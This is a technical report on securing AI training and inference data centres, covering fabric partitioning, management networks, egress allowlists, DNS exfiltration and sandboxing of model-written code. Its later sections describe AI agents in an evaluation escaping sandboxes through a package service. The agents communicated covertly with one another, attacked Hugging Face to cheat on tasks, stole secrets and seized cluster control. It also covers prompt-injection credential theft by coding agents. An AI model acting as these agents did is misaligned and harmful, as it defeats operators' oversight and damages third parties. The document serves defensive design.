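Partition membership depends on a 64-bit identifier stored in each network card. Oracle found that a customer with root access (full administrator rights) could change this identifier, although NVIDIA has described spoofing it as "nearly impossible". In its security overview, NVIDIA accepts that an untrusted card might report a false identity. The remedy is to give the subnet manager a map of which identifier belongs at which switch port. Oracle records the identifiers in the factory, and if one appears at the wrong port, the manager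 disables that port and leaves the legitimate card connected.

Partition checks don't apply to the packets that configure the fabric, so a server that could forge these packets might reprogram a switch. Devices therefore reject changes that lack a secret management key. Oracle gives every device its own key and replaces it daily. It also locks each customer's network card so that the server can't send configuration packets. This restriction matters when the manager is down, because under InfiniBand's recovery rules, a device that reports a wrong key and gets no reply within a set period stops enforcing the key. Setting the period to zero keeps the protection on indefinitely but makes recovery harder.

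These keys do not encrypt traffic, so someone who can tap a cable may be able to read it. NVIDIA's security overview says that InfiniBand keys serve as access tokens and play no part in cryptography, although the company's June 2026 announcement of preset security profiles described tenants as "cryptographically and logically separated".

Ethernet fabrics can enforce similar boundaries. Oracle's Ethernet clusters keep a switch port closed until the server authenticates, then assign the port to one customer's cluster. Slingshot switches can block packets unless both network cards belong to the same virtual network. The very fast links between accelerators in a rack, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, are partitioned separately. Separating training from inference on InfiniBand does not separate them on NVLink, so each fabric needs its own entry in the design and its own check.

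### Give the management plane its own network

Most servers in a data centre have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system, so a host firewall can't restrict it. Guo and Tomlinson point out that a BMC can change startup settings, install firmware and control how the server boots. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk.

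Attackers already exploit these controllers. In June 2025 CISA added a BMC flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities for the first time, as Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports. The flaw, in AMI's MegaRAC software, let an attacker bypass the login remotely. Network World's *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 36,000 vulnerable BMCs exposed to the internet. Aviatrix, a network security company, reports that 24,650 revealed password hashes before login. These counts cover data centres of all kinds, but any operator can avoid this exposure by giving BMCs no route to the outside.

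An attacker who controls the scheduler can cross segments without exploiting a firmware flaw, by starting a program in the training segment and reading the weights over a permitted path. In Slurm, a common scheduler for AI clusters, a daemon running as root can also grant jobs access to the Slingshot fabric. The subnet manager has comparable power because it assigns the partitions.

Firmware updates also reach every segment, and a malicious one arrives with legitimate permissions. Oracle's network cards accept only firmware with a valid signature. But the supplier may have signed a compromised file, so operators should also test each update on a few machines in the least sensitive segment before installing it on the machines that hold weights.

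The management plane therefore needs separate switches and cables, or at least a virtual network that no workload can join. NVIDIA's controller includes filters that keep customer traffic out of management networks. Within the management network, BMCs should accept connections only from a few administration servers and should not be able to contact each other. On an undivided network of 10,000 servers, one compromised BMC could attack 9,999 others, but if the switches isolate each port, it can attack only the administration servers.

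Schedulers and BMC administration should not share a network or a login either. Researchers need to reach the scheduler to submit jobs, which makes it the most exposed part of the management plane, but they never need to reach a BMC. Administrators should enter through one monitored gateway with strong authentication, and a second person should approve changes to partitions or firmware.

Attackers could also remove weights through the management network, a route named in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the policy institute IAPS. Operators often allow this network to send health data to equipment suppliers or accept remote support sessions. These connections need to be denied by default, just like those of the training machines, even though the management network may be slow and carry little data.

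### What a tenant cannot verify

Many AI developers rent their clusters, so another company controls most of these enforcement points. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the data centre operator has to guard against malicious code from either.

NVIDIA's *Scope and Boundaries* makes the Infra Controller responsible for separating customers from each other, and makes whoever builds a Kubernetes cluster responsible for the networking inside it. A customer that relies on the provider's isolation and writes no network policies may be isolated from other customers but still have no boundary between its own training and inference pods.

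Sharing a server is risky even when the traffic is separate. Friese and colleagues explain that Slingshot's original access check relied on Linux user IDs, which a user with root rights inside a container may be able to change to pose as someone else. They tied access to the container's network namespace instead, which the user can't alter. In *MTRDMA*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that one tenant on a 100-gigabit link could cut another's throughput from 91.5 to 3.3 gigabits per second by opening 100 connections. The link was less than half full, but the connections had filled the network card's small internal memory. Their software almost eliminated the effect for containers, but they describe it as a way to contain resource use, not as a security boundary. It doesn't help when a virtual machine controls the network card directly, because the host then can't intervene. A developer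 with unreleased weights should rent whole servers, and preferably whole racks, because NVLink partitions allow several tenants in one rack.

Whole servers still pass from one customer to the next. NVIDIA's controller marks a server as ready only after every requested fabric has applied its settings. According to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning*, a server can't go to another tenant until its old partition memberships are gone. Forced deletion is weaker because, by default, it doesn't wait for confirmation that the DPU has stopped forwarding the old tenant's traffic.

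The controller compares actual partition memberships with the intended ones every 60 seconds by default. If an administrator mistakenly joined two tenants just after a check, the connection could last about a minute. A single 400-gigabit port can carry three terabytes in a minute, enough for a large model. Automatic repair alone may therefore come too late, although an attacker would still need access to the memory that holds the weights.

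The tenant gets a status field that shows whether the fabric matches the requested configuration, but it can't inspect the partition table, the switches or the management network, or directly check that the fabric manager is reachable. A tenant with two accounts can test whether one reaches the other, but it can't rule out that an administrator can reach either. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI called for guarantees that unauthorised cloud engineers and data centre technicians could not access weights. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside a protected area of the hardware, can reduce the risk of such access, but it doesn't show how the provider has configured the network.

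Customers therefore depend on evidence from the provider, and some providers may not have turned on the protections they have. NVIDIA acknowledges that InfiniBand's isolation features are underused because fewer people understand them than Ethernet. NVIDIA offers three preset profiles. The basic one is for a single tenant, the second adds partitions between tenants, and only the strictest adds full management-key protection and limits on management traffic. A customer can ask which profile is active, who may change it, and whether the contract allows an independent auditor to compare the live partition table with the list of rented machines. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* reports that the security firm Lava Labs lists poor provider transparency as one of ten main risks for AI infrastructure. A provider that won't answer these questions may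 be adequate for work on public models but is a poor choice for unreleased weights.

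## Close outbound traffic and reopen what the work needs

The segment table covers traffic inside the data centre, but an ordinary cluster also opens many outside connections. Training jobs download libraries, containers and datasets. Servers check for updates, cloud services receive logs and backups, and many programs send usage statistics to their makers. Blocking all this at once would stop the work. The operator should first record the traffic, remove what nobody needs, replace downloads with internal copies, move cloud services to private links and send the rest through a proxy. Then the operator can block everything else, one workload at a time.

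### Shorten the list first

The recording should span at least one complete training run, because a job contacts different services when it starts, saves a checkpoint and finishes. It should include the names that machines look up in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. An address alone often doesn't identify the destination, because many websites share the addresses of one content delivery network. NIST's *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (2026) recommends logging lookups and keeping a history of which machine held which address, so that staff can trace a lookup to the machine that made it.

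Suppose the recording lists 400 outside names. The operator turns off the usage statistics, update checks and forgotten services that account for 150 of them. Another 180 are for packages, containers and datasets, which can come from internal copies. Cloud services that offer private links account for 60. The proxy then handles the remaining ten, which is few enough for one person to review properly.

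Some network dependencies exist only because of how engineers packaged the software. A container that installs its libraries every time it starts must be able to reach the package index. *Default-deny egress on GKE Dataplane V2* (2026), an engineering note about a small cluster of AI agents, recommends building the libraries into the container image and blocking the package index while the agents run.

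### Bring packages, containers and datasets inside

An internal mirror is a server that holds copies of outside packages. A pull-through mirror fetches a package from the public index when a machine first requests it, so any machine that can use the mirror can also make it connect to the outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in 2026, models under test escaped their sandboxes by exploiting an internal package service that had internet access.

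The safer design uses a separate fetcher, which downloads approved packages on a schedule, scans them and writes them to the mirror. The mirror has no route to the outside, so an attacker who takes it over from the training side still can't use it to reach the internet. Researchers have to wait for new packages, but the delay is reasonable on a cluster that holds unreleased weights.

The same arrangement works for containers and datasets. Jobs should request a container image by its hash, because a label such as "latest" can later point to a different image. Datasets arrive through the data transfer nodes, where Guo and Tomlinson consider monitoring and logging essential. In the six-segment example, the fetchers and mirrors belong in data intake, so training machines reach them over a connection the table already permits.

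A mirror also has to get each package from the right source. PyTorch published a package called torchtriton on its own index for nightly builds, the test versions of its software. In December 2022, according to PyTorch, somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source. The installer gave PyPI precedence, so people who installed the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious version. PyTorch renamed its component and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

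A mirror that merged the two indexes and preferred PyPI would also have served the malicious package. The operator should therefore tie each package name to one source and let jobs install only files with approved hashes. It also helps to import only versions that are at least seven days old. PyTorch discovered the package within a week, so that delay would have kept it out of the mirror. The operator needs a way to bypass the delay for urgent security fixes.

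### Put name lookups inside the policy

Torchtriton also shows that data can leave a network through DNS. Once a program loaded the package, the malicious code collected environment variables, the keys used for remote login and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It then uploaded them in encrypted DNS queries through an outside DNS server. It skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more, which rules out a large model's weights, but login keys and environment variables often give access to the systems that store weights. Wiz (2022) reports that the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

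A DNS lookup can carry data because a query for a new name normally travels to the server that handles that name's domain, and the name can contain a message to whoever runs the server. A firewall that blocks web traffic but permits any DNS query leaves this path open. Sending all queries through an internal resolver, a server that looks up names for other machines, only partly closes it.

| Lookups that the cluster permits | Torchtriton's upload | Data hidden in an ordinary lookup |
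|---|---|---|
| Through any DNS server | Passes | Passes |
| Only through an internal resolver that answers for every name | Blocked | Passes |
| Only through an internal resolver that answers for listed names | Blocked | Blocked, unless the attacker controls a listed domain |

NIST advises organisations to let only resolvers with the right policy contact the internet, and to always log queries for malicious or unauthorised domains. The rule for training machines can be even stricter. Their resolver needs to answer only for internal names, because the proxy can look up outside names for them. The Kubernetes policy shown earlier allows lookups through the cluster's DNS service, which usually forwards unfamiliar names to an outside resolver, so the operator has to turn that forwarding off.

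DNS can run inside an ordinary encrypted web connection, so blocking the usual DNS port does not stop all DNS traffic. An allowlist blocks DNS traffic sent this way as long as it doesn't include a public DNS service.

Many servers have both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address, and firewalls and routers often keep separate rules for the two. If an operator removes the IPv4 route to the internet but forgets the IPv6 route, programs that try both will still reach it over IPv6. The operator should either disable IPv6 or write every rule for both protocols, and then test each protocol separately.

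### Rules by address, domain and full URL

An outbound rule can specify a network address, a domain, or a full web address (URL) together with a method, which is the requested action, such as GET (fetch) or PUT (store). More specific rules can separate more kinds of traffic, but the proxy has to read more of the request to apply them.

| Rule | Illustrative entry | Suits | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
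| Address and port | 203.0.113.20, port 443 | A partner with its own fixed servers | Different websites at the same address |
| Domain | data.partner.example | A service where one organisation controls all the content | Different accounts or folders on the domain |
| URL and method | GET data.partner.example/corpus/ | A service that many customers share | Harmless and harmful data inside a permitted request |

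Address rules are simple and need no proxy, but they work only when addresses don't change. *Default-deny egress on GKE Dataplane V2* found that Anthropic publishes a fixed address range and promises notice of changes. The registry for npm, a JavaScript package manager, uses a delivery network with about 1,500 address ranges that change over time, so an address rule for it would keep breaking and would also allow traffic to other websites on the same network. The note's advice specific to Google's Kubernetes network was later withdrawn, after the cluster turned out to run a different one. An operator should check which kinds of rule the network supports before designing a policy.

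Rules based on domain names keep working when a server's address changes. An encrypted connection usually includes the domain name in readable form at the start, so a proxy can apply the rule without decrypting anything. But a malicious program on the cluster could give a permitted domain name while connecting to a different server, so the proxy should look up the domain itself and connect to the address it finds.

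Rules that filter by URL and HTTP method require decrypting the traffic, because encryption hides both. Such a rule can allow downloads from one folder and block uploads. But even a GET request can carry some data out, because the program chooses the URL and can put data in it. Allowing only exact file paths leaves less room for this than allowing a whole folder.

### A shared domain also admits strangers

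The insider with a private account at an approved storage service, mentioned earlier, can get past a domain rule too. Suppose a laboratory's allowlist permits storage.example, where it keeps its datasets. The rule then permits both of these addresses, although the second folder belongs to a stranger:

```
https://storage.example/lab-data/shard-17
https://storage.example/strangers-folder/shard-17
```

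An outside attacker who runs code on the cluster can use the second folder in the same way, and the laboratory's access controls don't apply there.

Praetorian, a security company, found this weakness at a customer that had otherwise closed its network well. The customer sent all outbound traffic from a private Kubernetes cluster through a proxy that refused general internet access. Its programs needed Google's cloud storage, so the proxy allowed the storage domain that all Google Cloud customers share. An attacker could have copied the customer's data to their own storage bucket (a top-level container for files) or brought in malware the same way. Allowing sites that host public code or models carries the same risk.

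A private link connects a cluster to a cloud service over the provider's own network rather than the internet, but other customers still share that service. cloudonaut's *Does your VPC endpoint allow access to half of the Internet?* points out that a private link to S3, Amazon's storage service, reaches every customer's buckets by default. The operator has to attach a policy that limits which buckets the link can reach.

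AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends a policy that allows a request only if the account making it and the storage it targets both belong to the organisation. If the policy checked only the account, employees could use company credentials to copy files into a personal bucket that accepts those credentials. If it checked only the storage, someone with outside credentials could use the link to reach company storage that accepts them. Google offers a similar service perimeter, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage threat model report* recommends it as protection against exfiltration even when an attacker has stolen credentials.

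The policy applies only to traffic that uses the link. A commenter on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, notes that the S3 link handles only buckets in its own region. Requests for buckets in other regions normally take the default route to the internet and bypass the policy, so the operator has to remove that route as well.

Exceptions for partners should name the partner's account as well as the bucket. If a partner deletes its bucket, a stranger may be able to create one with the same name, which is why AWS's sample policy checks the account. References to a deleted bucket can stay in use for a long time. Google Cloud describes a set of abandoned buckets that received more than 8 million requests in two months, including requests for software updates. An expiry date on each allowlist entry makes somebody check whether the destination still belongs to the partner.

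### One request through the proxy

Suppose the dataset fetcher, a program in the data intake segment, has to download a file that a partner has licensed to the company. It sends a request for data.partner.example/corpus/part-0042, which the proxy handles in six steps.

1. The fetcher connects to the proxy and proves its identity with a short-lived certificate. Its network address would be weaker proof, because Kubernetes gives the addresses of stopped pods to new ones.
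2. The proxy looks up the partner's domain through the approved resolver. It rejects any answer that points to an internal address. Otherwise, whoever controlled the domain could direct the proxy's requests to the company's own systems.
3. The proxy looks for a current allowlist entry that lets this fetcher reach this domain. If there is none, it refuses the request and logs the refusal.
4. The proxy opens an encrypted connection to the partner's server. It checks that the server's certificate is current, names the right domain and comes from an authority that the proxy trusts.
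5. The proxy decrypts the fetcher's request and compares the method and path with the entry. This request uses GET, asks for a file in the permitted folder and has no attached data, so the proxy forwards it. The proxy can also scan the file for malware when it arrives.
6. The proxy writes a log entry.

```
2026-12-05 09:14:07  dataset-fetcher  GET data.partner.example/corpus/part-0042
entry 3  allowed  sent 1.1 kB  received 2.0 GB
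```

The entry number lets a reviewer see who approved the connection and why. The byte counts let staff notice a fetcher that suddenly sends more than it receives. URLs and request headers often contain passwords or access tokens, so the proxy should remove those credentials before it writes the log.

Programs have to be configured to use the proxy. *Default-deny egress on GKE Dataplane V2* notes that curl and programs written in Python or Node follow the standard proxy setting, while some written in Go do not by default. A program that doesn't follow the setting cannot connect, because there is no other route out. This is safe, but it can confuse the person whose job has stopped. If the proxy itself fails, everyone's work can stop, so the note proposes running two copies.

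### The price of reading encrypted traffic

Websites encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), which is designed to stop anyone between the two ends from reading it. A proxy that inspects the traffic has to become one of the ends. Microsoft, which sells such a service, explains that inspection creates two TLS connections, one from the client to the proxy and one from the proxy to the destination. For the first, the proxy presents a substitute certificate in the website's name, signed with a key that the operator controls. The client accepts it only because the operator has installed a matching root certificate on the client. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) announced an NSA advisory on the risks of this practice.

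The most serious risk is theft of the signing key, because anyone who steals it can impersonate any website to every machine that trusts the root certificate. The operator should keep the key in dedicated hardware that signs certificates without releasing it, and install the root certificate only on machines that use the proxy. Because the allowlist contains only a few domains, the operator can also restrict the signing certificate to those domains, which an ordinary office network could not easily do. Client software that enforces the restriction will then reject a forged certificate for any other site.

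The proxy also handles every password, access token and private document in readable form. An attacker who takes it over can collect credentials from all the jobs that use it. The proxy therefore needs the same protection as the most sensitive system whose traffic it reads, and its administrators need close supervision.

Some software rejects substitute certificates. A program may accept only one certificate, or use its own list of trusted authorities instead of the machine's. Some servers require a certificate from the client, which the proxy can't supply unless it holds the client's private key. The operator can sometimes fix the client's settings. Otherwise the proxy has to pass the connection through unread and apply only a domain rule. Microsoft's traffic logs mark each connection as intercepted or bypassed, so the operator can count these exceptions.

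Inspection also takes time. A proxy that scans one gigabyte per second would take about five and a half hours to inspect a 20-terabyte dataset. The operator could let such a transfer through without inspection and scan the files during data intake instead.

A cluster with a short allowlist doesn't need to decrypt all outbound traffic. Inspection is most useful for domains where strangers can hold accounts, because a domain rule is weak there. It adds less for a partner's own server, which strangers can't normally use to collect files. Even with full inspection, a program can encrypt data before sending it, so the content stays unreadable after the proxy decrypts the connection. Refusing uploads to destinations that don't need them is more reliable than trying to recognise stolen files.

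### An allowlist for a training cluster

The example list below assumes the six segments described earlier, with the dataset, package and container fetchers in the data intake segment and the other four programs in the management segment.

| Entry | Opened by | Destination and rule | Purpose | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Package fetcher | Public Python index, GET for approved packages | Weekly import of libraries | Platform lead | 31 March 2027 |
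| 2 | Container fetcher | Chipmaker's registry, GET for two named images | Base software for the accelerators | Platform lead | 31 March 2027 |
| 3 | Dataset fetcher | data.partner.example, GET in one folder | Licensed text | Data owner | 15 January 2027, when delivery ends |
| 4 | Firmware fetcher | Server maker's download site, GET | Firmware updates | Operations lead | 31 March 2027 |
| 5 | Time server | Two outside time servers, by address | Accurate clocks | Operations lead | 30 June 2027 |
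| 6 | Log forwarder | Monitoring service, by private link, company account only | Off-site copy of security logs | Security lead | 30 June 2027 |
| 7 | Alert sender | Paging service, POST to one URL | Waking staff when a run fails | Training lead | 28 February 2027, when the run ends |

The training machines and the store that holds the model's weights are not on the list, because neither needs to open a connection to the outside. To reach the outside, an attacker on a training machine would first have to take over one of the seven listed programs or the proxy itself.

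The time server has an address rule because its protocol doesn't pass through a web proxy. The log forwarder and the alert sender need the closest review because they send data out. Stolen data is easy to hide in logs, which are bulky and irregular, so entry 6 also needs a volume limit. Alerts need very little text, so the alert sender can fill in fixed templates, which would limit a compromised training job to a few preset messages.

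The expiry dates work only if the proxy enforces them. It could warn an entry's owner two weeks ahead and then close the entry unless the owner renews it. When an owner leaves the company, a named successor has to take over the entry or let it lapse.

A serving cluster can have a similar list. Inference servers send answers over the connections that users opened, so they usually don't need to open any to the outside. Features that fetch a web page or an image at a user's request are harder, because nobody can list the destinations in advance. The operator can give that work to a fetcher in a separate segment that holds no weights. The fetcher could still leak parts of a conversation through the URLs it requests, so it should receive only the address it needs.

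### OpenAI's clusters in 2024 and since

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (5 June 2024) described how the company applied these ideas. OpenAI ran its research clusters on Microsoft Azure and managed them with Kubernetes. It denied outbound traffic by default and allowed only specific, predefined internet destinations. It used private links extensively to avoid routes to the internet and keep the allowlist short. It kept sensitive weights in storage reachable by private link, and access required approval from several people.

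OpenAI also acknowledged in the post that research sometimes needs exceptions, which it paired with compensating controls. An outside security consultancy had tested the environment. OpenAI did not publish the allowlist or the test results, and it deliberately withheld details of its detection systems. The post is therefore good evidence of the design OpenAI chose but weak evidence of how well it worked. Futurism, citing the Financial Times, later reported that a deny-by-default system cut OpenAI's computers off from the wider internet and required approval for external connections.

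After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that the workloads involved had no direct internet access, but that this restriction was insufficient when they could reach and exploit shared services. It also named cloud infrastructure and private network links as possible indirect paths, whereas in 2024 it had presented private links mainly as a way to shorten the allowlist. An operator should therefore check where each internal service can connect, because a job that takes over the service can reach those destinations too.

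OpenAI said it was restricting outbound access across its research clusters to a tightly controlled set of destinations. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another system, except through a service that supplies cached web content for specific tasks. Separate gateways and firewalls enforce these limits, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised workload from changing its own boundary. Approved connections also pass through systems that check for intrusions, exfiltration and unusual traffic volumes.

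OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets the goal that compromising one workload or supporting service should not be enough to gain access to the internet or another internal network. Other operators could use this goal to test their own designs. A pull-through mirror with its own internet access fails the test unless an independent control limits where it can connect. When OpenAI published the post on 18 August, it had only started to implement some of its new requirements. It reported great cost and delays to its research, and a significant number of workloads remained paused until staff could move them to the new environments.

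## Confine workloads that run code written by models

The allowlists described so far depend on knowing what a program needs. A training job opens the same few connections on every run, so an operator can record and review them. But code written by a model differs on every attempt. One attempt may install a plotting library, and the next may look for an unexpected dataset. Usually nobody reads the code before it runs, so the network rules have to be safe for any program, including a hostile one.

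Training can make the problem worse, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score. OpenAI reviewed a training run for a model that later broke out of its sandbox and found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common as training went on. People can also trick an agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a malicious prompt into a coding agent. In 24 of 25 repeats, the agent sent login credentials to an outside address. The instruction came from the user, so the model had no reason to suspect it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outbound traffic would reliably have stopped it.

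The code execution segment should therefore hold no weights, private data or reusable credentials. This protects the operator's property, but a capable agent can still attack other organisations from a sandbox that holds none of these. Closing the segment's outbound traffic prevents such attacks as well as theft, which is the main reason to close it elsewhere in the data centre.

### Packages and web pages without an open connection

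A sandbox with no network connection is the safest choice, and it works when the task's files include everything the code needs. Many tasks also need software packages or web pages, which the operator can supply in several ways.

| Choice | What the code can use | What stops working | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Files placed in the sandbox beforehand | Anything the task's author forgot | Escape to the host server |
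| Offline package set | A fixed collection of approved packages | Packages and versions outside the collection | A malicious package in the collection |
| Recorded copy of the web | Pages saved before the run | Logins, forms and pages that nobody saved | Planted instructions in a saved page |
| Per-task allowlist | Live sites named for that task | Sites that nobody named | Anything the permitted sites let a visitor do |

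Each sandbox can get packages offline from a read-only disk, so the code execution segment still opens no connections. The fetcher in data intake downloads and scans the packages, and the management segment installs the disk along with other updates. An internal mirror is more convenient, but it is a running service that code in any sandbox can try to attack. The operator can choose packages for the disk by recording which ones earlier runs requested.

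A recorded copy of the web returns an error when a page is missing and never sends the request onwards, so agents can't use it to contact other sites. A live cache fetches the missing page from the website, which makes it a proxy with all the risks of one. OpenAI gave some research sandboxes a live cache. It says that on 26 May 2026 agents used the cache to create a repository on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, and to set up a relay there that could contact other sites. OpenAI now allows live fetching only case by case, and not for high-risk workloads.

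Per-task allowlists are hard to review at scale. Suppose a training run has 5,000 tasks that each need three domains. At two minutes per entry, checking the 15,000 entries would take 500 hours. There is less to check if tasks share domains, but reviewers will still be tempted to approve entries in bulk.

A network that is too strict for its tasks also creates a security risk. On 8 May 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI received a spreadsheet task that linked to files on Google Drive. The agent couldn't reach the files from its sandbox, so it tried to get them by attacking the package service. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside evaluators to confirm before a run that each challenge can be solved. Amazon's test of reference solutions under the real network rules confirms the same thing for coding tasks.

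An operator should start with no network access, add offline packages and recorded web pages where tasks need them, and allow live network access only for the few tasks that can't work without it.

### Rules for programs and methods

Coding agents that help employees usually need some live network access. OpenAI (2026) describes its internal rules for Codex, its coding agent. The network policy allows expected domains, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A published example allows Microsoft's login service and every OpenAI subdomain, and blocks Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. Web searches use only OpenAI's cache. Administrators can prevent users from overriding these settings.

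Other rules apply to individual commands. Codex may list and view proposed code changes on GitHub outside the sandbox without asking. OpenAI can block dangerous commands or require approval for them. These rules match the beginning of a command and don't check what it sends over the network.

Network rules in OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents in sandboxes, can specify which program may connect and which HTTP methods it may use. For example, an operator could let the package installer download files from one index but block uploads from the installer and all requests from other programs.

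A rule that allows only GET requests will break Git downloads, because Git, the standard tool for sharing code, uses a POST request even to download a repository. The operator has to permit the specific POST path that downloads use. Rules that limit which programs can use the network protect less against hostile code than limits on destinations and methods, because a hostile script can start a permitted program and tell it what to send. If the Python interpreter is permitted, almost any Python code the model writes can use the network.

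Asking a person to approve each unfamiliar request is also unreliable. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. A sandbox that blocked the network by default and let the agent work freely inside it cut permission requests by 84%. In a training run with thousands of sandboxes, nobody is available to answer, so the proxy should refuse requests to unfamiliar domains.

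The weakness of shared domains, described earlier, also affects agents. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, needs to contact Anthropic's API. An outside researcher showed that a file with hidden instructions could make the agent upload a user's documents through that API to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it permits every function available at that domain. Its proxy now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. By the same reasoning, the entry for all OpenAI subdomains in the Codex example is broad.

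### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented test of a sandbox with one permitted path took place at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws, and had turned off safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work. Most of the later activity came from an internal research model trained to be persistent, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

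OpenAI gave each run its own container, with tools such as a command line and Python, and controlled the container's network access separately. The containers could not contact public package registries, but they could install packages through Artifactory, a JFrog package manager that OpenAI hosted itself. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described package installation as the only network access the evaluation allowed. Artifactory had internet access so that it could download packages, and many workloads shared an Artifactory credential.

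The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet through it. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for ways to cheat on the evaluation. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents in Artifactory, during training | OpenAI reconstructed this later |
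| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An OpenAI team saw some of this at about that time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory and scanned the research network | A monitoring tool flagged the scan, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI found the compromise, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations |
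| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A monitoring alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation |

OpenAI connected the two investigations and informed Hugging Face on 20 July, then disclosed its models' role on 21 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI tools with much of the detection and analysis. OpenAI's decisive alert was about unusual use of Artifactory's accounts and came 54 days after agents first reached the internet through Artifactory.

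OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know what the other team had seen in late May. Their repairs removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known vulnerable paths and limited the requests that agents could make. But the sandboxes could still reach a service with internet access, so agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the day after OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations.

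### The rule and its exception

On one reading of the incident, denying by default failed. OpenAI wanted to keep the agents off the internet, but the agents reached it twice by the same general route. Real networks always have exceptions to this rule, so it makes little sense to judge the rule without them.

The other reading is that the deny-by-default rule worked, and the failure was in the exception that allowed access to Artifactory. On 9 July an agent gained full administrator rights on the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent got out only through Artifactory.

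OpenAI's accounts of the route differ. The July statement described agents moving through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access, which would suggest that part of the network lacked the outbound rule. The August technical report, which followed a longer investigation, traces the route through Artifactory itself. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour but did not check OpenAI's technical findings, so OpenAI is the only source for the claim that the connection was refused.

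The second reading explains the mechanism better, but it doesn't justify the design, which included the exception. The agents needed to attack Artifactory only because a rule prohibited direct connections, and with that rule in place, the security of the whole boundary depended on a complicated package manager.

### What the package service connected

A firewall that lets a sandbox contact a service also lets through attacks on that service, because it can't distinguish them from ordinary requests. A flaw in the service is therefore as serious as a flaw in the firewall. Operators should treat every permitted service as part of the boundary and remove functions that the sandboxes don't use. For example, a sandbox that only installs Python packages doesn't need a service that also handles container images, Ruby packages and plug-ins.

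A shared service also connects its users to each other. OpenAI meant the evaluation's agents to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An operator who lets 1,200 sandboxes each connect to one service that stores what they write also lets 719,400 pairs of sandboxes communicate.

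These links let agents share discoveries, so a flaw one agent found became available to the rest. Many agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the messages were among those 198.

Limiting the agents' permissions would not have been enough to separate them. According to METR, the agents could post messages with only the permissions needed to install packages, and could see traces of other agents' downloads in the cache. Requesting a new package changes any pull-through cache, and other users may be able to detect the change. A read-only disk or a separate package store for each run avoids this.

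The service's outbound access deserves as much attention as the sandbox's. Artifactory needed to reach only a few package registries, but agents could make it contact arbitrary addresses. An independent firewall that allowed only those registries would have blocked most of the agents' later activity. Some risk would have remained, because strangers can publish packages on public registries. Using a fetcher that the sandboxes can't contact removes the direct path out of the sandboxes.

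A package service should run on separate servers, without credentials for other systems and without any account that can change the network. On 19 July, agents moved from an Artifactory container to its host server and then gained administrator control of the Kubernetes cluster. They read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. They also created load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic, and these may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

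OpenAI's immediate response was much stricter than its repairs earlier in July. It blocked all outbound traffic from the research sandboxes, deleted their private links to the web cache and later removed Artifactory from the environment. It also required every sandbox to run in a small virtual machine, which isolates the sandbox from the host server more strongly than an ordinary container does.

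### No single compromise should open the network

OpenAI aims to ensure that taking over one workload or service does not give access to the internet or another internal network. OpenAI applies its strictest safeguards to its Astra models, which it believes may have critical cyber capabilities, and to all other cyber-related work.

OpenAI's August plan puts one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set in the wider cluster. The table below tests an illustrative version of this design. Each sandbox runs in a virtual machine, and rules on its host server let it reach only a package store. A separate cluster firewall lets the host servers reach only that store and stops the store from opening any connections. The host servers run only sandboxes.

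| What the attacker takes over | What still blocks the way out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One sandbox | Host rules and cluster firewall | Passes |
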